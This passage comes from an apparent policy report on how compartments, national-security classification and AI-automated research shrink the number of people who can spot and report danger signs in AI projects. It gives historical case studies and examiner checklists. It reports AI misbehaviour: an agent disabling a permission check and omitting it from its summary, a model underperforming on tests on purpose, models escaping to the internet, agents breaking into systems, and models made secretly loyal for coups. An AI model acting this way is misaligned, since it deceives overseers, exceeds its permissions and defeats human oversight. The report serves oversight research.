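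Restricting access to a model's weights excludes few potential witnesses, because people can use the model and read its transcripts without being able to copy it. RAND noted that most uses do not require free access to the full weights. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, but let other outsiders use its most capable models through an online interface. Researchers who study a model's internal calculations, however, may need closer access.

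Restricting knowledge of the training methods can do more harm. If a model passes every honesty test, but only the training team knows that its training data included those tests, nobody else can tell that the results are weak evidence of honesty.

| What the company restricts | What a thief could gain | What staff without access lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A copy to run without limits | Little, if they can still use the model and read its transcripts |
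| Training methods | A cheaper way to build a similar model | The ability to recognize signs that depend on how the company trained it |
| Use of the model | A chance to misuse it | First-hand experience of how it behaves |
| Test transcripts | Knowledge of its abilities and weak points | Most of the direct evidence of danger |

An auditor can accept that very few people have access to a model's weights and still object if equally few can read the transcripts. When a company says that 15 people have "access to the model", she should ask which kind of access it means.

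### When each compartment holds half of the sign

Compartments can reduce the number of people who know a secret. They can also divide the evidence so that each person knows only part of it and can't see the pattern.

Suppose 30 testers find that a model is bad at writing software that breaks into computers. In another compartment, 30 engineers use the same model every day and find it very good at a nearly identical task. Neither group is alarmed, because the testers were hoping for a low score and the engineers do not know the score. Only someone who knew both facts would suspect that the model was doing badly in tests on purpose.

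If all 60 people knew both facts and each had a 1% chance of reporting within a year, the chance of a warning would be about 45%. Removing half of them would lower it to 26%. Dividing the evidence so that nobody knows both facts lowers it to zero, even though all 60 people are still there. An auditor should count only the people who are on both lists, because adding the lists together would give her 60 possible witnesses when there are none.

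Dividing the evidence doesn't keep people from recognizing the danger when one half is alarming by itself. If the engineers saw the model break into a real company's computers, 30 people could recognize the danger without knowing any test scores. The auditor therefore has to decide which facts a person would need to recognize each danger sign.

### The General Motors ignition switch

A company can fail for years to connect two facts even when nobody has deliberately kept them apart. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes such a case. Valukas, who investigated it, was a former federal prosecutor whose law firm already worked for General Motors (GM).

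In 2002 a GM engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch for the company's small cars that was far below GM's specifications. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that in 2004 a Chevrolet Cobalt stalled on a GM test track when the driver's knee brushed the key fob, because the switch slipped easily out of the "run" position. The airbags also did not work when the switch was out of that position. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* explains that GM had designed them to stay off when the car was off, so that they would not injure people in parked cars. By GM's count, the switches caused more than 50 crashes and at least 13 deaths before it recalled 2.6 million cars in 2014.

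Valukas found that GM engineers, customers and motoring journalists had all experienced the cars stalling, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch*. But GM staff classed the stalls as a matter of "customer convenience", so they got less attention than a safety defect would have. GM also knew how its airbags worked, since it had designed them. The staff who dealt with the stalls did not connect them with how the airbags worked, which Valukas blamed on their failure to understand "how the car was built". The U.S. House of Representatives' *2005-2007 Cobalt/Pursuit/G5 Front Airbag Non-Deployment* (2014), a GM document published for a hearing, puts both facts on one page.

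GM even had a committee of engineers from different vehicle systems who, according to Valukas, were supposed to recognize when a problem in one part affected another. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes his remark that the switch passed through "an astonishing number of committees". From 2006 GM's lawyers also saw accident claims, and ACC Docket notes that GM's safety and litigation lawyers sat on the same settlement committees. This overlap was not enough, because someone also had to realize that a stall could be dangerous and treat it as urgent.

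Secrecy did play a part. In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger version of the switch. According to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), GM did not know who had approved the change until a lawsuit years later, and DeGiorgio testified that he was unaware of it. Fortune (2014) called his alleged deception perhaps the most important reason for the delay. The World Socialist Web Site (2014) quotes Valukas's finding that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Conjecture's preference for talking rather than writing had a different purpose, but it could also leave an investigator without written records.

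Most of the rest was ordinary poor communication. Valukas did not describe an access list that stopped an engineer studying stalls from asking a colleague about airbags. In an AI company's compartment, the rules may forbid someone from asking the right question, or forbid a colleague from answering it.

In early 2007, years before GM acted, a Wisconsin state trooper named Keith Young investigated a fatal crash and linked the ignition switch to the airbags' failure to deploy. He could examine the wrecked car, but outsiders usually can't examine an AI model that a company uses only internally.

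A duty to report did not solve the problem either. US carmakers must tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration about a safety defect within five working days, and the agency fined GM $35 million for failing to do so (NHTSA 2014). Such a duty has little effect while staff treat the defect as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem.

Critics reject Valukas's explanation. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said he had found no conspiracy to cover up the facts (DBusiness, *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*), but the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called the affair an "institutional cover-up". The Center for Auto Safety (2014), which Nader co-founded, told Valukas that he had left out material showing that GM's top managers regarded stalling as a safety defect. Its head pointed out that carmakers had issued more than 300 safety recalls for stalling between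 1966 and 2013. If the critics are right, the stalls were a danger sign by themselves, and many people at GM could have recognized it. The failure would then be due more to people's unwillingness to act than to the evidence being divided among them.

According to Valukas, evidence at GM stayed divided for a decade without any formal compartments. The case doesn't establish how much longer the evidence would have stayed divided if GM had had them.

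### What an examiner should ask for

To reconstruct who had known what, Valukas's team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed more than 41 million documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*. An examiner at an AI company will rarely have time for that. She should ask for records that the company can produce within days:

1. A register of all compartments, from whoever admits people to them. Ordinary employees may not know how many there are. Codewords will do at first if the company needs to protect the techniques themselves.
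2. The access list for each compartment, with the date on which each person joined or left, who approved it, and whose requests the company refused.
3. The permissions actually in force for code, data, transcripts and chat channels, so that she can compare them with the lists.
4. The logs of who opened the main test results, and when.
5. The dates of the main tests and of the decisions to use or release the model.
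6. The names of safety staff in each compartment, and of everyone who belongs to more than one.
7. A sample of the summaries that passed between compartments, together with the originals.

Suppose a company tests a new model from 10 to 20 March and plans to release it on 2 April. The examiner combines the lists and dates and gets these figures, which are invented for this example.

| Compartment | People | Safety staff | Safety staff read in before 10 March |
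|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | 40 | 2 | 0 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 25 | 6 | 5 |
| Internal use | 200 | 9 | 9 |

The examiner compares the names and finds that only one member of the safety staff is in all three compartments, although the company can truthfully say that it has safety staff in each. The company gave that person access to the training compartment on 28 March. While the tests were running, no one on the safety staff could check whether the training data had included the test questions. The one person who can now check has five days before release and may need to rerun the tests.

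Late access of this kind is a warning sign, and the examiner should check the same records for others. Safety staff may have received only a summary of the results, even though full transcripts exist. The only people in both halves of a project may be the executives who want to release the model. The person who decides whom to admit may also be responsible for meeting the release date. Someone may have been removed from a list soon after raising a concern. If the logs show that people opened files before their listed joining dates, somebody may have written the list afterwards.

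Any of these can have an innocent explanation. A safety researcher may have joined the company in March, or a team may have split in two because it had grown. The examiner can test the explanation by comparing how long different people waited to be admitted. If the company admitted engineers within two days of their requests but kept safety staff waiting for three weeks, she should ask who held up those requests and why.

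## How to find out who may see and speak under national-security secrecy

When a government classifies part of an AI project, it formally decides that releasing certain information would damage national security. In the United States, the law then limits who may see that information and whom they may tell, so the company's access list is no longer enough to show who can give a warning. An examiner has to find out both who can see a danger sign and whom they may lawfully tell about it.

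### What classification adds to a company compartment

Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret if they expect its release to cause, respectively, damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. A person may see it only if an agency has cleared her, she has signed a non-disclosure agreement and she needs the information for her work. A cleared safety researcher does not meet the last condition just by being worried about a project.

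For the most sensitive work, an agency can set up a special access programme, which requires people to be on its own access list as well as hold the ordinary clearance. The order requires that list to be "reasonably small". The list can limit access in Congress too. For some defence programmes, the Pentagon may inform only eight members, the senior member of each party on four committees.

Conjecture could fire someone who broke its secrecy rules, but an employee with a security clearance who gives national defence information to someone not entitled to it can go to prison for up to ten years under the Espionage Act. The Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

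Clearance also excludes people for reasons unrelated to their jobs. The US government normally clears only citizens. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that a standard background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come originally from China. The person best able to recognize a danger sign may therefore not get clearance in time, or at all.

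Under the 2009 order, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that someone produced for it. A transcript from a company's own test, on the company's own computers, normally falls outside the order, however alarming it is. The main exception is nuclear weapons design, which is secret under the Atomic Energy Act no matter who works it out. The order also forbids officials to classify information to hide a violation of law or avoid embarrassment. The same model can therefore produce some danger signs that are classified and others that are not, and the examiner needs a separate count for each.

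### Whom a cleared employee may tell

If the AI agent had switched off the permission check on an intelligence agency's classified network, an engineer at the developer who was cleared and read into the program might find the transcript, but she would have few options for acting on it.

| Person she might tell | May she share the classified details? |
|---|---|
| A colleague read in to the same work who needs to know | Yes, but he is inside the project too |
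| The agency's inspector general, or the one for all the intelligence agencies | Yes, through a secure channel |
| The House or Senate intelligence committee | Yes, normally after going to an inspector general |
| Her company's head of safety, if he is not read in | No |
| An outside safety researcher who is not cleared | No |
| A journalist | No |

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 allows employees of the main intelligence agencies and their contractors to report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside a government agency. The term covers serious problems and violations of law in an intelligence activity, but not differences of opinion about policy. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the report seems credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence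 committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the head of the agency and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

Another law (50 U.S.C. 3234) forbids reprisals against contractor employees who lawfully report to inspectors general, the intelligence committees or certain senior intelligence officials. The report must concern something like a violation of law, gross mismanagement or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who reports a deceptive model would have to argue that it fits one of these descriptions. The law leaves enforcement to the president and does not give the engineer a right to sue.

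How well the law protects an engineer for reporting the same behaviour can depend on which agency bought the work. If the customer is a part of the defence department that does no intelligence work, the law on defence contractors (10 U.S.C. 4701) protects reports to a wider group, including any member of Congress, the Government Accountability Office and the company's own managers who handle misconduct. An employee who gets no remedy from the department can eventually go to court. Being on this wider list does not authorise anyone to see classified material. If the engineer's manager is not read in, she can tell him that she has a concern but cannot show him the transcript.

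The engineer cannot lawfully share the transcript with a colleague outside the programme, even if he is the company's best expert on deceptive models, because he has no official need for the information. An uncleared safety researcher lacks both the need and the clearance. A journalist meets none of the requirements, and her readers would include foreign governments. So the engineer often cannot ask the people who could tell her whether she has understood the transcript.

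She may have a way around this if the model also runs outside the classified network. If colleagues see the model switch off a check in an ordinary company test, that observation is not classified, and they can discuss it. She should get the agency's security office to agree before suggesting the test, since her reason for suggesting it could reveal a secret.

Secrecy can greatly reduce the number of potential witnesses. If 30 people at a developer could recognize the sign, but only ten of them hold clearances and only three of those are read in, there are three potential witnesses. If each has a 1% chance of reporting in a given year, the chance of a warning that year is about 3%, compared with 26% if all 30 were potential witnesses.

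### The NSA's surveillance programme after 2001

A secret surveillance programme shows what can happen when officials let in too few people to check each other's work. In October 2001 the National Security Agency (NSA) began searching for terrorists by intercepting international communications without warrants. Congress later required a review, and on 10 July 2009 the inspectors general of five departments and agencies published an unclassified report. They had interviewed more than 200 people, although Democracy Now!'s *Gov't Report* (2009) notes that several central figures refused to speak to them.

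According to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*, the inspectors general found that only three people at the Justice Department were read into the programme in its early years: Attorney General John Ashcroft; James Baker, an intelligence policy lawyer; and John Yoo, a deputy in the office that advises the government on what the law allows. The White House relied on Yoo alone to assess whether the programme was legal, which the inspectors general called "extraordinary and inappropriate". He wrote his first memo supporting the programme on 2 November 2001, weeks after it had started.

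The National Security Archive's *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009) reports that Yoo's memos contained factual errors, omitted key cases and legal provisions, and did not go through the department's usual peer review. Ashcroft approved the programme for two and a half years under what the inspectors general called a "misimpression" of what the NSA was doing.

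An auditor counting witnesses to the bad legal analysis would start with three people, then exclude Yoo, who wrote it, and Ashcroft, who misunderstood the activities it covered. That leaves Baker, who counts only if he had read the memos. People who could have received complaints were missing too. The NSA's own inspector general was not read in until August 2002, so for the first ten months the official whose job was to receive complaints did not know the programme existed.

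Yoo left in 2003. When more Justice Department lawyers gained access and asked how the programme worked, they found the flaws. The department refused to approve an extension, and in March 2004 two White House officials went to the hospital room where Ashcroft lay heavily medicated to get his signature. The deputy attorney general, James Comey, hurried there to stop them. Bush then renewed the programme on the word of his White House counsel. Comey and FBI director Robert Mueller threatened to resign, and Bush agreed to change it.

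The *New York Times* revealed the wiretapping to the public only in December 2005. One of its sources, Thomas Tamm, was a Justice Department lawyer who had never been given access to the programme. He told *Newsweek* in 2008 that he had worked out from his colleagues' behaviour that something irregular was going on. An access list can therefore miss somebody who will speak, but Tamm could offer only a suspicion and not the memos. Much of the evidence stayed secret for years. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General released part of its classified report on the programme only after the *Times* sued for it.

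Adding reviewers helped in this case, and they did not have to be members of the public. But the number of people may have mattered less than who chose them. Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union accused the White House of giving access only to people who would reach the conclusions it wanted. If he was right, a second lawyer chosen the same way would have changed little. A former Bush official defended keeping the group small, telling the *Los Angeles Times* that the government was reeling from the September 11 attacks, expected another attack and did not want to lose a technological advantage.

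We can learn little from this case about how easily people would notice danger in an AI system. A trained lawyer can read a memo and notice that it omits a statute, but an engineer may read a whole transcript and miss a deception that only further tests would reveal. We also can't estimate a typical delay from this case or from Grimes's three leaks, because undiscovered cases are missing from the record.

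### The Manhattan Project

People who compare a future AI project with a secret weapons programme usually mean the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. At its peak it employed nearly 129,000 people, according to AI Frontiers. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, believed each worker should know only what his job required. Most of the workers who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Most members of Congress did not know either, although officials briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944.

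Groves wanted the same separation at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the weapon. Its scientific director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, argued that physicists could not solve the problem without talking to each other. He won a weekly colloquium at which the scientific staff discussed the whole project. The army still censored their letters and restricted their travel, so they could speak fairly freely within the laboratory but hardly at all to anyone outside.

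That freedom made it easier to check whether the first explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, as some of the physicists feared. They did the calculations, argued about them and concluded that it would not. In his AI Futures Project post, Kokotajlo expects a secret AGI project to face equally high-stakes arguments, "only with fewer calculations and more speculation".

The best-known objections to using the bomb came from the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose scientists had built the first nuclear reactor. They knew what the project was for, and by the spring of 1945 they had finished much of their part and had time to think about the consequences. On 11 June, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck completed a report. The committee recommended demonstrating the bomb on a desert or a barren island before using it on a city, and warned of an arms race if the United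 States attacked without warning. Franck took the report to Washington and left it for the secretary of war, Henry Stimson. Days later, a scientific panel that included Oppenheimer advised that no demonstration seemed likely to end the war.

Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman. Seventy people at the Chicago laboratory signed the version of 17 July. Szilard sent it through official channels, and Groves held it until 1 August. It then went to Stimson's office, and Truman apparently never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

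The 70 signatories were about one in 1,800 of the project's peak workforce. The thousands of people at Oak Ridge who did not know what they were making could not have warned of its danger. The case is less useful for predicting whether a warning would succeed. The Chicago scientists disagreed with the government about how to use a weapon that worked, rather than revealing a hidden fault in it, and the officials they addressed already knew what it could do.

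Manhattan Project scientists had more influence once they could speak in public. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that they helped found the Federation of American Scientists in 1945, and that the federation supported the 1946 law that put atomic energy under civilian control.

### Classified use of frontier AI

No government is known to have classified a frontier developer's main training work, but some uses of finished models and some government tests are classified.

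In February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the classified systems of the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the models run only in the cloud and that OpenAI operates the safety filters itself. The company promises that cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". It calls this one of the ways it can check that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or automating high-stakes decisions.

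The promise matters because those researchers could become human witnesses. But OpenAI does not say how many there are or what "in the loop" means. A researcher who reads transcripts every day could recognize a danger sign, while one who advises on filter settings twice a year might never see one. This is also the company's own account, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reported at the time that the two sides had apparently not yet signed a formal contract. An update on 2 March said that the NSA and the department's other intelligence agencies would need a new agreement before they could use OpenAI's services, so for now the law on defence contractors would probably be the one that protects these employees.

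National-security agencies also use models from developers other than OpenAI. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, even though the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in a dispute over contract terms. Mythos was not on general release. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reported that "a patchwork of agencies" had access, but that CISA, the agency that protects civilian networks, did not yet have it.

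Forethought points out that government contracts often require "zero data retention", so the developer keeps no copy of what users ask or what the model does. An automatic filter may still block a request as it arrives, but afterward the developer's staff have nothing to read, and any transcript is held by the government. OpenAI does not mention in its account how long it keeps records of classified use. If it keeps none, the only human witnesses would be people who watched the session live and government staff with access to the department's logs. Those government staff may know much less than the developer's staff about how models deceive.

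### Classified testing

On 2 June 2026, President Trump expanded the NSA's role in testing frontier models with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order told the NSA and other agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may choose to give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days, under conditions that, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), include confidentiality and cybersecurity.

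Only early access is voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result, since the agency informs them "as appropriate". The law firm Cooley's summary, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this approach with that of the European Union, which publishes its criteria for sorting AI systems by risk.

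National-security secrecy can split evidence of danger between the government and the company, as compartments can within one company. The NSA may have a model's low hacking score while only the company's engineers know how well it hacks in everyday use, so neither might notice a mismatch.

Some of the government's testing is unclassified. By May 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, including some of models that companies never released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. But *CAISI Letter* (2026), from US Senator Budd's office, cites reports that CAISI was ordered to stop publishing its findings. If those reports are true, the public may see less of CAISI's work even though government experts see as much as before.

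The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models" but did not name the companies taking part in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). An outsider therefore cannot tell which developers' models have gone through it.

### What the Super Intelligence Force has done

On 4 October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates the government's AI policy. Most of the force's known work so far concerns reporting by companies, though one might have expected an intelligence chief to bring more secrecy.

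In the force's first case, which was public, Anthropic disclosed in October that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice version of the form failed to load. The force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that Anthropic itself had reported this incident to the government.

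The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). It assigned Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, to build a system for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, but two days later Clayton said in an interview that it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

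On 16 October the NSA and two civilian agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The practices include channels for receiving reports and independent external auditors, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In early December the companies that had signed a White House accord in September met officials again. According to iDNES.cz's Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), they promised to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and to convene an independent oversight committee by 31 January 2027.

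These steps could add people who see danger signs, and so far they look more like public supervision than the secret shared with the White House that Kokotajlo predicted. But Michael's system is for companies that want to report or have to, so an employee whose company stays silent needs a separate channel. The Pentagon has also become less open about its own AI office, which it renamed the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts urged the office to share as much with the public as it had under its old name.

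### The case for secrecy

Spies target AI companies. In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room where executives discussed research and dealings with the government. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reports that Clayton cited the case when he called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities". He did not claim that a state was behind this case. An employee who can plant a microphone can also smuggle out test results, and a classified project can reduce that risk by screening and watching its staff more closely than a company usually does.

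Some findings are also dangerous to publish in full. On 2 December the NSA announced that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption systems in use. The Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reports that the companies joined the government in calling for upgrades. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, so full details could have helped them before anyone had replaced the weak systems, but the public was still warned.

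Secrecy can even add expert witnesses. A developer may refuse to show its training methods to an outside academic but accept a government specialist who faces prison for leaking them. Cleared examiners can also compare several companies' models, which an employee of one company can't do. The public may never learn these examiners' names, so someone who counts only known overseers could undercount. The NSA surveillance case partly supports this argument, since lawyers who were cleared insiders found the flaws before any newspaper published the story. It also shows that the existence of cleared reviewers doesn't prove that anyone independent has looked.

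### Questions to ask about classified work

An examiner without a clearance cannot read the transcripts, but she can put these questions to the developer and the agency:

1. Which agency is the customer? The answer decides which law protects employees and whom they may tell.
2. How many of the developer's staff are read in, how many of those work on safety, and when did each gain access? The developer may be able to give numbers without names.
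3. Who keeps the transcripts, and for how long? If the developer keeps none, she needs to ask who at the agency reads them.
4. Is anyone in the inspector general's office read in to this particular work?
5. Has the NSA told the developer its test results, and may the safety staff see them?
6. Have the cleared employees received written instructions on whom they may tell, including how to reach the intelligence committees?

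The agency may refuse to give even the numbers. The examiner should then record the count as unknown and ask for a cleared auditor to check it, since a statement that "cleared staff are in the loop" could mean that 20 people read the transcripts or that one person has access but has never read them.

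## How to measure what people still see when AI systems do the research

When AI agents run the experiments that employees used to run, a company can end up with fewer people who see the research, even if it restricts no one's access. An examiner therefore has to measure how much of the research people read, as well as who has access to it.

### Fewer people, smaller shares and summaries

Suppose 30 researchers on one project run 3,000 experiments a month, and each of them watches her own 100. Someone sees every experiment. Then the company brings in agents, which has three effects:

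- The project needs fewer people. Ten researchers direct the agents, and the other 20 move to different work.
- Each person sees a smaller share of the work. The agents run 30,000 experiments a month, but the ten researchers still have time to open only 100 each, so nobody opens the other 29,000.
- People read AI-written summaries in place of raw records. For 900 of the 1,000 experiments they open, the researchers read only the agent's closing summary. They read the full transcript of the other 100.

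People used to watch every experiment, and now they read the raw record of one in 300. If the 20 researchers came back and worked the same way as the other ten, people would still read the records of only one in 100. An examiner who looked only at the size of the team would therefore miss most of the change.

Summaries do the most harm when the danger sign is deception. The agent that switched off a permission check left this out of its summary. If another AI system condensed 500 such summaries into one line about the success rate, that line would leave it out too, without adding anything false. A summary is enough for some other danger signs. If a model solved a pathogen design problem that earlier models couldn't, the summary would probably mention it first.

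Only the transcript shows that the check was off for a while. The agent's code doesn't show it, and neither does its summary. Once the agent had turned the check back on, the program differed from the original only by the repair, so a colleague could read every changed line and approve the change.

Researchers may also look at each other's work less often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that several teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI links this to researchers asking agents instead. Asking agents probably saves everyone time, but a colleague who helps with a broken experiment has no stake in its result and might notice something odd that its owner missed.

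### Whether AI workers would keep secrets better than people

*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 blog post, considers whether a company could hide an extreme case of automated research called an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people in every field that matters. The author expected one within a few years. The usual objection is that some employees would talk, but the author replied that most of the workers would be AI systems. The author also warned that the post might not meet readers' standards for rigour.

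The argument starts by imagining a researcher on a secret military project in North Korea who can't leave the site for years. Her superiors give her lie-detector tests, listen to her conversations, check everything she writes and perhaps feed her false news about the rest of the project. Such measures are expensive and slow down human work, but the author expected them to be cheap with AI workers. An AI system could not leave its workplace. The company could store all its inputs and outputs, question it far more invasively than it could question a person, and erase its memory.

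A company that wanted secrecy could then take several steps:

1. It replaces much of its research staff, especially junior people, with AI workers. It moves the staff to other teams, since a wave of departures might look suspicious.
2. It uses AI systems to watch all internal computer use for attempts to blow the whistle.
3. It uses them to profile employees, and keeps likely whistleblowers off sensitive projects.
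4. It divides the remaining people into silos. AI assistants grant each person extra access when a task requires it, so the silos slow the work down less.

The last step removes one of the main drawbacks of compartments, which is the time people spend approving transfers and writing summaries. If an assistant can release exactly the necessary facts within seconds, much stricter compartments become practical for the company.

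Four of the author's five objections also apply to the secret project that Kokotajlo predicted: training might require contact with many customers, foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway, staff might leak, and companies must keep raising money. The fifth is that data centres and their electricity use are hard to hide.

The author thought these objections reasonable but not decisive. A company could sell weaker models to pay for the work, or use its best ones to make money in a field such as quantitative finance. A data centre that serves weak models to customers looks much like one that runs powerful agents internally, and most of the building would happen before the intelligence explosion started. One reviewer of the post also doubted that companies would change so fast or disregard their employees' wishes so much. Overall, the author judged a secret intelligence explosion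 "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

Events in 2026 have weakened the premise that AI workers stay where their employer puts them. Four Anthropic models reached the open internet (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*), and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. An agent that gets out is not a human witness, but outsiders may notice it, which makes the project harder to hide. If a company stores everything its AI workers do, those records are also evidence that an outside examiner could read, unless the company deletes them.

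The post is mainly about who might talk, but employees can also refuse to do the work. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar write that even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate. With advanced AI, they argue, a leader could develop weapons "without needing any human workers who might whistleblow". The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and no other human would have to know.

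In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson said that people who try to take over a government from within must now offer their helpers some plausible justification, which limits what they can do. AI companies may face a similar limit. If removing a safety test takes 40 engineers, several may object, and the company may drop the idea without anyone outside hearing of it. Counting witnesses doesn't measure this internal check, so replacing those engineers with AI could do harm even if the chance of an outside warning stayed the same.

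Davidson and his co-authors were writing about systems much more capable than those of 2025, and they did not expect AI systems to be blindly loyal by default. They recommend training AI research systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties or get around security. If that works, AI systems could refuse some of the requests that people refuse now. But the leader these refusals are supposed to restrain may also control the training.

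### How much work the developers say they delegate

Nearly all public evidence about the automation of AI research comes from what companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes these disclosures as "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The best-known figure is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, which says that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase in May.

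In September Anthropic published a broader measure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company examined Slack messages and other internal records, then rated its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, an AI research organization. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without humans. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading" the work.

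| Self-reported figure | What the company measured | What an examiner would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% (Anthropic, May 2026) | Merged code that Claude wrote | Did a person read it first? |
| 26% (Anthropic, August 2026) | AI research and development that Claude "leads" | Does the supervisor read transcripts or only results? |
| About 30,000 (Anthropic, August 2026) | Agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform | How many people direct them? |
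| 3.1 (OpenAI, mid-August 2026) | Eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work in its research organization | How much of that work does anyone look at? |
| Over half (OpenAI, about six months of 2026) | Successful agent tasks, of a kind that would take a person four to eight hours, in which someone stepped in at least once | What did the person read before stepping in? |

The 26% was up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic put more than 90% of the work it measured at AL3 or above and none at AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, where people still direct the AI closely. An older survey of Anthropic employees gives a rough baseline. They said they used Claude in 60% of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. The survey results are employees' impressions, while the newer index is based on ratings of work records, so comparing them doesn't give a precise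 trend.

The share of work that people see can't be calculated from these figures. If 30,000 agents run day and night, they do the equivalent of 90,000 eight-hour shifts every day, far more than any staff could watch in real time. At OpenAI, a researcher who did nothing but watch agents live could cover about a third of her share. But a person can read the record of an hour's work in less than an hour, and much of it is probably dull.

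The figure for human help is more informative about witnesses. Someone who corrects an agent has looked at part of its work, so over half of OpenAI's successful tasks of that length had at least one potential observer. As agents improve, they will need less correction, and people will see less of what they do. People also mainly correct work that is visibly going wrong, and the agent that switched off the permission check finished its task without help.

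### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) measured what happened to human attention at a customer-support software company that adopted AI coding tools. The company does not build frontier models. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the shared code.

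The researchers studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company had labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

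The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. People also reviewed less closely. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, and people approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

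The table combines these shares with the growth in volume to show how the amount of reviewing changed, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
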